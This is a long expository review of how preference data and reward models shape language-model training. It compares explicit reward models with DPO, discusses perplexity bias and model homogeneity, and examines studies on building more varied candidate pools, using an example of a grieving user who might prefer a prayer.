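Razin and colleagues attribute the gap to wording instead. They trained both kinds of model on prompts that ask whether the reader agrees with a statement, with four agreeing responses as winners and four disagreeing ones as losers. They then tested the models on paraphrases of these responses. The explicit models scored the agreeing paraphrase higher every time, while the implicit models did so only about 2% of the time.

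DPO can score an unseen disagreement above an unseen agreement even when raters preferred agreement. Suppose raters prefer "I agree" to "No, I disagree". The reference policy continues "I" with "agree" or "concur" equally often, and "No, I" with "disagree" or "object" equally often. Training with DPO then raises "agree" to 80% and lowers "disagree" to 20%. Because the probabilities after each opening must add up to one, "concur" falls to 20% and "object" rises to 80%. If the openings keep their old probabilities, "No, I object" now has an implied score of β log(0.8/0.5) = β log 1.6, which is higher than the β log(0.2/0.5) = β log 0.4 for "I concur". Real training would also make the opening "No" less probable, which would offset some of this difference.

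An explicit reward model avoids the problem because its last layer calculates the score from the hidden representation, a list of numbers that the language model computes for the whole text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so training the model to score "I agree" higher also raises its score for "I concur".

Kim and colleagues found that one step of DPO on a single pair made a response close in meaning to the winner more probable. This seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues' result, but Razin and colleagues trained for much longer and compared paraphrases of winners with paraphrases of losers. A paraphrase of the winner can become more probable and still score below a paraphrase of the loser.

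They repeated the comparison with six models of up to 8 billion parameters, each trained either on general chat data from UltraFeedback or on mathematics solutions from RewardMATH. For the models trained on chat data, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
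| Chat | Same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Other mathematics solutions | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better when the wording changed, although they still lost about 9 points on chat when responses were paraphrased or translated. Some of that loss may come from the test itself, because GPT-4.1 could have improved a clumsy response while paraphrasing it, and the test kept the original preference labels. Implicit models did better when moved from chat to mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. Training on mathematics solutions did not help either kind of model judge chat or code.

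### Four styles for one prompt

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) instead test whether a reward model can tell which of several good responses suits a particular user. They take existing prompts, such as a request to define armed robbery, and give each one four styles. A style is described by its level from 1 to 5 on formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Any two styles must differ by at least 8 levels in total. For armed robbery, one response is highly formal, terse, semi-technical, strictly objective and loosely structured, while another is casual, verbose, simple, highly subjective and rigorously structured. Their levels differ by 4, 4, 2, 4 and 3, a total of 17 out of a possible 20.

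For each prompt, one of seven language models writes the four responses. Two other models rate the responses for quality, variety of style and similarity of meaning, and a third settles disagreements. A set must score at least 7 out of 10 on each. Zhou and Li also check mathematical answers, run any code, discard sets that contain refusals, and read a fifth of the final items themselves.

A model then sees all four responses and writes a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that response is the best. The prompt for the formal definition describes a lawyer preparing documents for a criminal case, and the prompt for the casual one describes someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases. The finished benchmark has 1,097 sets of four responses.

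Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and model judges. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an explicit reward model, was the most accurate on pairs, at 70.0%, and picked the right response out of four 49.2% of the time (chance is 25%). Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, did about as well when asked to rank the four responses (49.3%), but its ranking stayed the same across all three wordings of the prompt only 16% of the time, against 58% for the Skywork model. Among models built on Tülu 3 8B, the explicit reward model got 62.7% of pairs right and the implicit one 55.4%, which fits Razin and colleagues' results.

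Zhou and Li change the prompts as well as the responses in RMGAP, so the benchmark does not measure response shift alone. It does show that a reward model can choose wrongly about half the time even when every style is available and the prompt points to the right one. A reward model that favours certain styles whatever the prompt would fail in this way. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found such preferences in four reward models, which chose responses with added jargon or vague statements much more often than human raters did. Models wrote all of the prompts and responses in RMGAP, and no user confirmed that the intended response was the best.

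The believer in the earlier example is worse off than RMGAP's users, because nothing in her message, "I'm struggling with a loss", shows that she would like a prayer.

### The pull towards predictable text

When the training data does not determine a reward model's score for a response, the score must depend on something else, possibly how predictable the text is. Predictability is usually measured by perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. Perplexity is 2 if a language model gives each token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives each a probability of one tenth.

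In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-30B reward models on one kind of data and tested them on another, in 69 combinations. For example, a model trained on Python problems did well on questions about US history. In other tests, when a prompt forbade a certain kind of answer but mentioned a $100 reward for giving it, reward models often preferred the forbidden answer.

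The researchers compared these models with a rule that uses no preference data and always picks the response with lower perplexity. The reward models agreed with the rule on 70% of the test examples but with the correct answers on only 66%. They also tended to make the same mistakes as the rule, and this overlap grew with model size.

It is unclear why the reward models preferred low-perplexity responses. They may have learned this as a shortcut, because low perplexity often went with the correct answer in the training data. If so, the preference should be stronger where low perplexity was a better guide to the correct answer in training, but Clymer and colleagues found only a weak relation (correlation 0.2). They suggest instead that reward models more easily pick up features common in pre-training text, though they call their evidence for this weak. Their tests also changed prompts and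 responses together.

Later studies support parts of this. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had ten reward models score single tokens as answers to short questions. When the question asked for the best thing, all ten gave higher scores to more frequent words, and controlling for how positive the words were did not remove the effect. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) used the same method and found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma favoured different values, matching differences in the probabilities that the base models gave to the words. The reward models' values also differed when the researchers trained their own on different base models while controlling the source and amount of preference data, which is good evidence that pre-training is the cause.

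Both of these studies scored single tokens, and the results may not hold for whole paragraphs. Two studies of longer answers used model judges instead of reward models. In *Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025), three models that check mathematics were more likely to mark a solution wrong if its perplexity was high. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found a modest correlation, about −0.3 to −0.4, between perplexity and a judge's preference. The judge also favoured English answers over Chinese ones at the same difference in perplexity.

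Even a small bias of this kind matters, because the KL penalty already favours text that is probable under the reference policy. In the earlier example, training with β at 0.5 raised the share of religious comfort from 5% to 28%. If the reward model scores the religious reply half a point lower because it is unusual, the share reaches only 12.5%.

### What the candidate pool has to supply

With an explicit reward model, a developer gains little from adding rewordings of replies that raters have already compared, since the model can mostly generalize to them from the originals. Varied wording is more useful for DPO, which may otherwise make paraphrases of the winning replies less likely. Neither method is reliable for a reply of a different kind, such as a prayer when every candidate was secular. If the data includes no comparisons between prayers and secular replies, the prayer's score may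 depend mostly on which base model the developer chose.

Some of the improbable responses in preference data also need to be good. If they are all clumsy, raters will reject them, and training will further push the reward model to score improbable text low. Raters who tend to prefer typical text would make this worse.

Correcting a reward model may not take many comparisons. When Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on at most 650 examples from the new kind of data, accuracy came close to 100% in most of their tests, while models without such examples averaged 66%. But their pairs contrasted clearly good responses with clearly bad ones, and the models may have picked up accidental cues in the new data, so a question on which raters disagree would probably need more examples.

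A developer can find out where comparisons are missing by training the reward model without one source, such as one model family, and testing it on comparisons between that source's responses. The drop in accuracy estimates how much the reward model would misjudge responses from a source it was not trained on. Raters still have to judge the left-out responses, and the test cannot measure errors on a kind of response that no source in the pool produces.

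## Drawing candidates from several model families

Developers can add other models to the candidate pool to show raters replies that one model seldom writes. The candidates in Anthropic's early data came from a single model family, meaning a group of models from one developer that share much of their training. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), crowdworkers chose the more helpful or more harmless of two model-written responses. Anthropic's own assistants wrote these responses, so a habit common to those assistants would appear on both sides of most comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes updating the models about once a week with fresh human choices, but every version belonged to the same family.

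### How the datasets choose their models

In *UltraFeedback* (2023), the dataset several experiments above use, four models from a pool of 17 answer each prompt and GPT-4 scores the answers. If the four are drawn uniformly, each model answers about 24% of the prompts, so a model with an unusual habit is missing from about three quarters of the candidate sets. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to respond like it, so it favours some sources over others in a mixed pool.

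Chatbot Arena is a free public website for comparing models. A visitor writes a prompt, and the site draws two models and shows their answers side by side without names. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the site changes how often it draws each model as models come and go, so its pool changes over the years. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, reported over 240,000 votes after several months, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at over 3 million. The site's purpose is to rank models, so it uses formulas such as Bradley-Terry to fit one score per model instead of one per response.

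Voters on Chatbot Arena have four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. A religious voter can use the last one to reject two secular replies.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes 1,500 English-speaking participants from many countries, including samples that match the census populations of the UK and the US. They talked with models about value-laden and controversial subjects. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered a participant's opening message, and the participant rated each answer. One model then continued the conversation, giving two answers per turn, so only the first turn compares different models. Each rating links to a profile of the participant, so a developer could fit separate reward models for religious and non-religious participants.

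NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 also uses 17 models. Wang and colleagues picked them from models that were popular in August 2024 and whose licences allow commercial use. They come from only six developers, with six models from Mistral and four from Google. Two different models answer each prompt. Of the 136 possible pairs, 25 come from a single developer, so if all pairs were equally likely, about 18% of prompts would get both responses from the same developer's models.

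Three to five people scored each of the 40,476 pairs in HelpSteer3 on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). People with degrees judged the science questions, and people with work experience in software judged the code. Wang and colleagues then kept the three scores that agreed most and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. They also dropped any pair that a rater had marked as having no valid response.

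This cleaning removes careless ratings, but it can also remove a minority's preferences. Suppose five people compare a secular reply, shown first, with a prayer, shown second. Two believers prefer the prayer and give the pair a 2, while the other three give it −2. The three scores that agree most are all −2, so the dataset records a unanimous preference for the secular reply.

Meta drew its candidate responses for Llama 3 from several of its own models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training. After each round, Meta deployed several models and sampled two responses to each prompt, each from a different model. The models could differ in their training data and preference-training recipe, so one might be stronger at code than another. Some entries contain an edited version of the winning response, which ranks above both originals. Meta trained its reward models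 on the data from all rounds, but ran DPO only on the latest batches.

| Dataset | Source models | How the candidates in a set differ | Candidates per prompt | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Anthropic's own assistants | Two samples from one family | 2 | Crowdworkers |
| UltraFeedback | 17 models | Four different models | 4 | GPT-4 |
| Chatbot Arena | A changing public roster | Two models that the site draws | 2 | Visitors to the site |
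| PRISM | 21 models | Different models in the first turn, samples from one model afterwards | Up to 4, then 2 | 1,500 participants with profiles |
| HelpSteer3 | 17 models from six developers | Two different models | 2 | Three to five paid annotators |
| Llama 3 | Meta's own current models | Two models with different data or recipes | 2, sometimes with an edited third | Human annotators |

### A pool with five generators

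A recent recipe also varies the sampling settings. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, took 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback's collection and had five generators answer each one. They set a temperature for each generator and a value of top-p, which limits sampling to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters then scored and ranked the five answers. The table covers the 3,854 prompts with five complete answers.

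| Generator | Temperature | Top-p | Average score | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.25 | 0.90 | 18.7 | 32% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.90 | 17.6 | 22% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.90 | 17.3 | 28% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.95 | 16.7 | 16% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.80 | 0.95 | 4.0 | 2% | 80% |

Four of the five generators are Qwen models, the smallest of which was included to supply weak answers. The fifth, Llama, has the same settings as the first 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator and nearly the same average score, but its answers ranked first more often and last almost three times as often. So Llama's answers apparently differ from the Qwen answers in ways that affect the reward model's scores. The higher temperature on the second 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator mostly lowered its reward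 model scores a little.

Haldar and colleagues were training on full rankings, so they wanted the five answers to each prompt to differ clearly in quality. They kept a prompt only if each answer scored at least half a point above the next, which left 2,279 prompts. This rule would discard a set in which a warm secular reply and a warm prayer scored the same, even though that set would show which raters prefer each kind of reply. The answers that remain therefore differ mainly in quality. A developer who wants different kinds of reply needs to know how much the model families differ when their answers are equally good.

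### How similar different models' answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with open-ended prompts from real conversations, such as a request for a motto or a product description. Each of 25 models answered each of 100 prompts 50 times at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. The researchers compared answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 for near-identical texts, and answers to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

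Jiang and colleagues found that a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of the combinations of model and prompt. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a Qwen model and 0.81 with GPT-4o, although the three models come from different companies. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o even shared phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our", when they described a line of phone cases. For each prompt, the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 came from about 8 different models.

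These numbers make the models look more alike than they are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated prompts are too weak a baseline, because any two sensible answers to the same prompt share a topic, a tone and a rough length. Using answers from Jiang and colleagues' own models, they measured the similarity of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. The figure of 8 models is also hard to interpret. It would be 1 if every model's answers were entirely distinct, and about 22 if the models were indistinguishable.

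Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute that the answers are concentrated. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers included a river. Many of the rarer metaphors came from five models that tend to list several, and among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river. It is unclear how this compares with people, who have likened time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

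### Models and people naming a tree

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids embeddings by asking models for single words. Parikh gave 105 models from more than twenty developers 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", eight times each, at a requested temperature of 1.0. For trees, 95% of the answers were "oak". In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of the answers, and in the median category the most common word made up 58%. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

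For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with an older survey in which people listed members of each category. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers. For trees, oak made up 95% of the models' answers and 31% of people's. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. One exception was countries, because most people named their own.

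Pooling eight answers per model could confuse a model repeating itself with different models agreeing, so Parikh also gave each model one vote, its most frequent answer. In the 14 categories for which he had everyone's answers, the models' votes were as varied as if they were split evenly among 2.2 answers, compared with 8.9 for people. This is strong evidence that models agree on one-word answers, but it may not carry over to whole paragraphs. The people were American undergraduates in about 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could, and a broader group would probably have given even more varied answers.

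Models that avoid the most common answer also tend to agree on the second one. Mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, and mango made up 77% of the fruits other than apple. Related models' uncommon answers are still somewhat similar. Of the 93 models with a relative in the census, 56 had uncommon answers most similar to a relative's, compared with about 43 in Parikh's simulations without family ties.

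Which developer built a model seems to matter less than how heavily the developer tuned it. Parikh scored each model by how improbable its answers were, given the other models' answers. The score is in bits, and each extra bit means that the answers were half as likely. Models from the leading American developers averaged 1.54 bits and those from Chinese developers 1.59, so adding Chinese models to a pool of American ones would gain little by this measure. Models tuned by hobbyists or for role-play averaged 2.50.

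Two versions of DeepSeek V3 scored 1.61 and 3.23 despite sharing a base model, which supports Meta's method of varying the training recipe within one family. But much of the gap comes from wider sampling. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, the scores fell to 1.48 and 2.03.

The agreement seems to begin before preference training. Parikh tested open models at successive stages of training. In all three families with intermediate versions, the largest shift towards the common answers came during supervised fine-tuning. In one of these families, with 32 billion parameters, the share of answers that matched the most common one rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after fine-tuning. The base models already ranked the most common answer first among the popular ones in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance.

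### Similar content, different wording

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, separate what answers contain from how models word them. They collected at least 30 answers per prompt from each of 18 models, on 279 open-ended prompts from which they had removed instructions about style and format. They compared the answers on 25 measures and turned each measure into a normalised similarity:

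$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

D_intra is the average distance between two answers from the same model to the same prompt, D_inter between answers from two different models to the same prompt, and D_random between answers picked at random from all prompts and models. N is 1 if answers from two different models are as close as two answers from the same model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random answers.

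| Measure of distance | Same model | Different models | Random | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of whole answers | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Matching sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Length in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.433 |
| Overlap of short word sequences | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Type of opening phrase | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

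In the first two rows, as in Jiang and colleagues' work, different models give answers with similar content. In the other rows, the models differ a good deal in wording and length, and their opening phrases are almost as different as those of random answers. Embeddings barely capture such differences. When Qiu and colleagues asked people to rate 90 pairs of answers, embedding scores had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of similar meaning, compared with 0.61 for sentence-by-sentence matching. The embedding scores had no significant correlation with ratings of similar form.

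They also compared fifteen open models from five families, with one release per family in each year from 2024 to 2026. Newer models repeated themselves more, which again agrees with *Artificial Hivemind*. The distance between models fell 10% on the embedding measure but rose 9.6% on the sentence measure, and it rose on 14 of the 21 measures that changed clearly. So the families may be becoming more alike in general content but less alike in detail. The comparison covers only small and medium-sized models and English prompts, and the models' sizes changed from year to year.

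For preference data, a second family is therefore a good source of new wording. On the prompt about loss, its reply will probably differ in opening and length but still recommend patience and talking to friends. New wording mostly helps DPO, since explicit reward models already handle rewordings fairly well. The families' different habits also make it easy for a reward model to learn which model wrote a reply instead of what makes it good.

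If families do give equally good answers of different kinds, human raters become more important. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each answer or pair of answers. Scores from reward models and model judges matched the human ratings less well when the answers were similar in quality or when the people disagreed. GPT-4's choices in UltraFeedback are probably least reliable on such pairs.

### Why 17 models can count as six

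The census allows a rough calculation of what more models add. Apple makes up 83% of the models' answers about fruit and mango 77% of the rest, which leaves 3.9% for all other fruits. If a candidate set holds four answers from this pool, its chance of including any other fruit is 1 − 0.961⁴, or about 15%. The set would need 18 answers for an even chance of including one.

Orange is a closer parallel to the missing prayer, because it was the first fruit that 14% of people named but accounted for only 3 of the models' 828 answers. At least one of four people would name orange 45% of the time, compared with about 1.4% of the time for four models. It would take about 166 model answers to reach a 45% chance.

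Using several models helps when they give a rare reply on different prompts. Suppose every model in a pool offers religious comfort on 10% of prompts about grief. If the models do so independently, at least one of four will give a religious reply on 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, of the prompts. But the models may all respond to the same cue, such as the user mentioning a church, and then any number of them still covers only the same 10% of prompts. On those prompts every reply is religious, so raters never compare a religious reply with a secular one. In the middle column below, the models all give the same kind of reply on half of the prompts and reply independently on the rest.

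| Models answering each prompt | Independent | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 34% | 22% | 10% |
| 17 | 83% | 47% | 10% |

In the half-shared case, 17 models cover as many prompts as six independent ones. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much of the agreement between models on personal questions is shared in this way. The census suggests the shared part is large for simple one-word choices.

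One source that often gives a rare kind of response can improve coverage more than many sources that seldom give it. In the earlier coverage ratio example, a trained policy offered religious comfort 28% of the time and the source of the candidates offered it 0.1% of the time, a ratio of 280. The ratio is still 280 for a pool of 17 models that each offer it 0.1% of the time. If a developer replaces one of them with a source that offers it 25% of the time, the pool's average rises to about 1.6% and the ratio falls to 18.

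The ratio also depends on how often that source appears. If the developer draws four of the 17 models at random for each prompt, as in UltraFeedback, the unusual source answers 24% of the prompts, and about 6% of candidate sets contain a religious reply from it. If it always writes one of the four candidates, 25% of sets contain such a reply and the ratio drops to about 4.4.

A developer who wants an unusual source can sample a few dozen replies from each prospective model, using prompts on which users are likely to differ, and count the kinds of reply that the pool lacks. Zhang and colleagues ran a related test comparing 21 models with a single model. Reading the replies also helps, because some unusual answers are wrong. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave the most unusual answers in the census, and 32% of its answers came from no other model. Parikh checked 22 of these and found that 15 were valid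 members of their category. Most of the other seven were not, such as "barometer" for a kind of weather, and raters would reject answers like that.

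## Raising the temperature versus asking for answers that differ

A developer whose models mostly agree can also look for variety within a single model. The usual way is to raise the sampling temperature, but the developer can also ask the model for several replies that differ from one another.

### What a higher temperature changes

Suppose a model has begun its reply to the grieving user with "Take comfort in", and only three words can come next. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "time" is 80%, of "friends" 16% and of "God" 4%. The rescaling described in the first section gives the values at other temperatures:

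| Temperature | "time" | "friends" | "God" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| 1.5 | 68% | 23% | 9% |
| 2 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

A higher temperature makes "God" more likely, but the order of the words never changes. At extremely high temperatures all three approach one third.

A real model assigns some probability to many thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point. Suppose the three words share 99% of the probability in the same proportions, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the last 1%. At a temperature of 1.5, the unsuitable tokens get 44%, and "God" gets only 5.1%. At a temperature of 2, they get 87%, and "God" drops to 1.7%, less than at the start. Top-p sampling can cut off many of these tokens, but it can also cut off rare sensible words.

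Temperature also acts on one token at a time, whereas the kind of reply depends on the whole text. "Time", "friends" and "rest" all lead to secular advice, so a model that switches among them more often changes its wording but not its message. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o answered "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times at a temperature of 1, and all four replies began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind.

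### How often four draws include a rare kind of reply

Set coverage is the share of candidate sets that contain at least one reply of a given kind. If a model gives that kind of reply with probability p, and the developer draws four replies independently, all four miss it with probability (1 − p)⁴. Set coverage is therefore

$$1 - (1 - p)^4$$

With p at 4%, coverage is about 15%, as with the rarer fruits in the previous section. If a temperature of 1.5 raised the share of religious replies to 9%, as in the table, coverage would be 31%. With p still at 4%, the developer would have to draw 23 replies to reach 60% coverage. Raters won't read 23 replies, but the developer could draw that many and choose four to show them, as a later section describes.

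Independent draws also waste places in the set by repeating the same kind of reply. With negatively correlated sampling, including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. If a quarter of the replies in the pool are religious, four independent draws include at least one religious reply in 68% of sets, while negatively correlated sampling can put exactly one in every set.

But spreading replies out barely raises coverage of a very rare kind. A set has only four replies, so coverage can't exceed four times the kind's share of replies. If the kind makes up 4% of replies, the limit is 16%, only slightly above the 15% from independent draws. Raising coverage much further requires making the rare kind more common as well.

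### What 15,000 people preferred

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compared the two approaches in a study they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. They first measured which replies people prefer. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), matching each sample to the country's population on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and picked a favourite from four replies.

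The replies differed mainly along two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, an international poll. One dimension runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority) to secular-rational values (reason and individual choice). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions). The researchers chose these dimensions after an exploratory study with about 200 people per country, who could describe the reply they wanted if none of the candidates suited them. About 70% of the 60 prompts tested one of the two dimensions, and the rest tested views on gender roles or individualism.

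For each prompt, the researchers selected three of the four replies by hand, one from each end of a dimension and one balanced. The fourth was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's default reply. The researchers scored a secular-rational or self-expression choice as 1, a balanced choice as 0.5 and a traditional or survival choice as 0, and averaged each person's scores. The averages were distributed similarly in all five countries, centring on the balanced position and spreading widely on both sides.

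The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models and sampled 20 replies to each prompt from each model at a temperature of 1. A judge built on GPT-4o compared every reply with the balanced one that people had seen. In English, nearly all the models had average scores on the secular-rational and self-expression side of the two dimensions. The researchers found that 41% of people made choices whose average was at least as high as the models' lowest score on each dimension. This figure doesn't measure how often a person would like a model's reply.

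The 41% also leaves out every choice of the default Llama reply, which people picked more often than any other. They chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Random picking would give 25%. The researchers excluded these choices because the default was usually a second secular-rational or self-expression reply, which made the options unbalanced. Including them moves people's scores towards self-expression, though many people in each country still score on the survival side. People may also have liked the default for reasons unrelated to values, such as its style.

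Excluding so many choices leaves little data per person. An American who saw 20 prompts saw about 14 on the two dimensions, or roughly seven on each, and fewer than three of those seven remain after the exclusions. Someone who picked at random among the other three replies three times would average at most one third or at least two thirds 74% of the time. Some of the spread among people is therefore noise. Each model's score is averaged over all the prompts, so it naturally varies less. The survey is still good evidence that models lean one way, but weaker evidence that 59% of people want something else.

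The lean depended on the language. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models were somewhat more spread out, and in Hindi several moved towards traditional and survival values. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B for an introduction to a paper about Wikipedia, it wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity in English, and about free access, neutrality and saving time in Hindi. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a developer could get varied candidates by generating replies in one language and translating them into another.

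### One sentence that changed the candidate sets

At a temperature of 1, a set of four replies from one model included at least one traditional reply 15% of the time and at least one survival reply 30% of the time, averaged over the models. Lowering the temperature had no consistent effect on the values the replies expressed. The researchers did not test temperatures above 1.

They then asked each model for four replies in a single call, with an instruction that began "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" but did not name any of the four values. Set coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values. Of GPT-4o's four new replies to the procrastinating user, one welcomed a break, one offered to talk through the unfinished task, one suggested starting with five minutes of it and one praised slowing down.

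By the limit described above, coverage of 60% requires traditional replies to make up at least 15% of all replies. With independent draws, the share would have to be about 20% on every prompt. If the model gave traditional replies about 4% of the time before the instruction, the instruction made them roughly four times more common and spread them over more sets. But that earlier rate is uncertain, because a model that gave only traditional replies on 15% of prompts and none on the rest would also have a coverage of 15%.

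### Training on three candidate pools

Better coverage is useful only if models can learn from it in training. Zhang and colleagues took 6,071 opening prompts from PRISM and built three pools of candidate replies. In the first pool, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote four independent replies to each prompt at a temperature of 1. The second pool used PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models. In the third, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote four replies in one call, with the instruction to represent diverse values.

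GPT-4o then played a rater who cares about a single value. As the traditional rater, for example, it compared the replies in each set in pairs and chose the most traditional one as the winner. The researchers repeated this for the other three values, which produced four preference datasets per pool from the same prompts.

They adapted Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in four ways. Prompt steering put ten example prompts with their winning replies into the model's instructions and left the model itself unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning trained on the winning replies alone. DPO, which ran after supervised fine-tuning, used three pairs per prompt, each with the winner and one of the losers. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, sampled several replies to a prompt and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. GPT-4o provided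 the reward by comparing each new reply with one of the candidates in the dataset.

Finally, GPT-4o compared each trained model's replies with the original model's and counted how often the trained model's reply better expressed the value in question. A model that had learned nothing would win about 50% of the time. The table gives the results for DPO, with the smaller model first.

| Value to learn | One model, temperature 1 | 21 models, temperature 1 | One model, asked for diverse values |
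|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% / 51% | 53% / 52% | 70% / 64% |
| Traditional | 49% / 50% | 56% / 53% | 81% / 82% |
| Self-expression | 68% / 59% | 63% / 62% | 96% / 87% |
| Survival | 51% / 58% | 62% / 60% | 81% / 85% |

Using 21 models helped a little with traditional and survival values, which agrees with the calculations in the previous section. Using one model with a different instruction helped much more. Across all three fine-tuning methods, win rates were between 43% and 68% with the two ordinary pools, and Zhang and colleagues summarise the results with the third pool as about 70% to 90%. That summary is fair for traditional and survival values, but the range for secular-rational values was only 55% to 70%.

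Results improved for secular-rational values even though the ordinary pools were already full of secular replies. When all four replies in a set are secular, secular raters can't show that they prefer secular replies to traditional ones, just as believers can't show the opposite preference. The gain was probably smaller because the original Llama models were already secular, so the trained model's reply often tied with the original's.

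The varied pool did not help in every case. With prompt steering, the 8-billion-parameter model won 43% of comparisons on survival values when its examples came from that pool and 49% when they came from the 21 models. Ten examples may be too few to convey the preference, or the model may not have followed them.

The GRPO results are harder to interpret because the strength of the KL penalty, β, also differed. With the ordinary pools, some models collapsed into refusing or answering "no" to almost everything, so the researchers set β as high as 0.4, compared with 0.1 or 0.05 in many of the runs with the varied pool. A stronger penalty would by itself lower the win rate. But for traditional values with the smaller model, β was 0.1 for both the varied pool and the single-model pool at a temperature of 1, and the win rates were 83% and 51% respectively. This suggests that the candidates made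 a large difference apart from the penalty.

### A judge that grades its own labels

GPT-4o both chose the winners and scored the trained models. Zhang and colleagues argue that this does not undermine their main claim, because the test measures whether training can pick up the judge's preferences, even if the judge has a slightly wrong idea of traditional values. With ordinary candidates, training mostly could not. Their argument seems right for that claim, since training can't pick up a preference from four replies if the judge finds no relevant difference between them.

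The argument gives weaker support to the claim that asking for diverse values works. If the judge relies on obvious cues, such as the words "faith" and "family", replies written to order will be full of them, a model trained on those replies will learn to use them, and the judge would then reward them in the final test. Human raters might find the replies crude. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge was right 85.8% of the time on the traditional dimension and 78.3% on the survival dimension, with half credit when only the judge or only the researchers called a tie. No one who holds traditional values rated the trained models' replies.

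Judge error also affects the coverage figures. A judge that wrongly labelled 4% of secular replies as traditional would report 15% coverage for a model that never gave a traditional reply. That error rate is too low to explain the rise to 60%.

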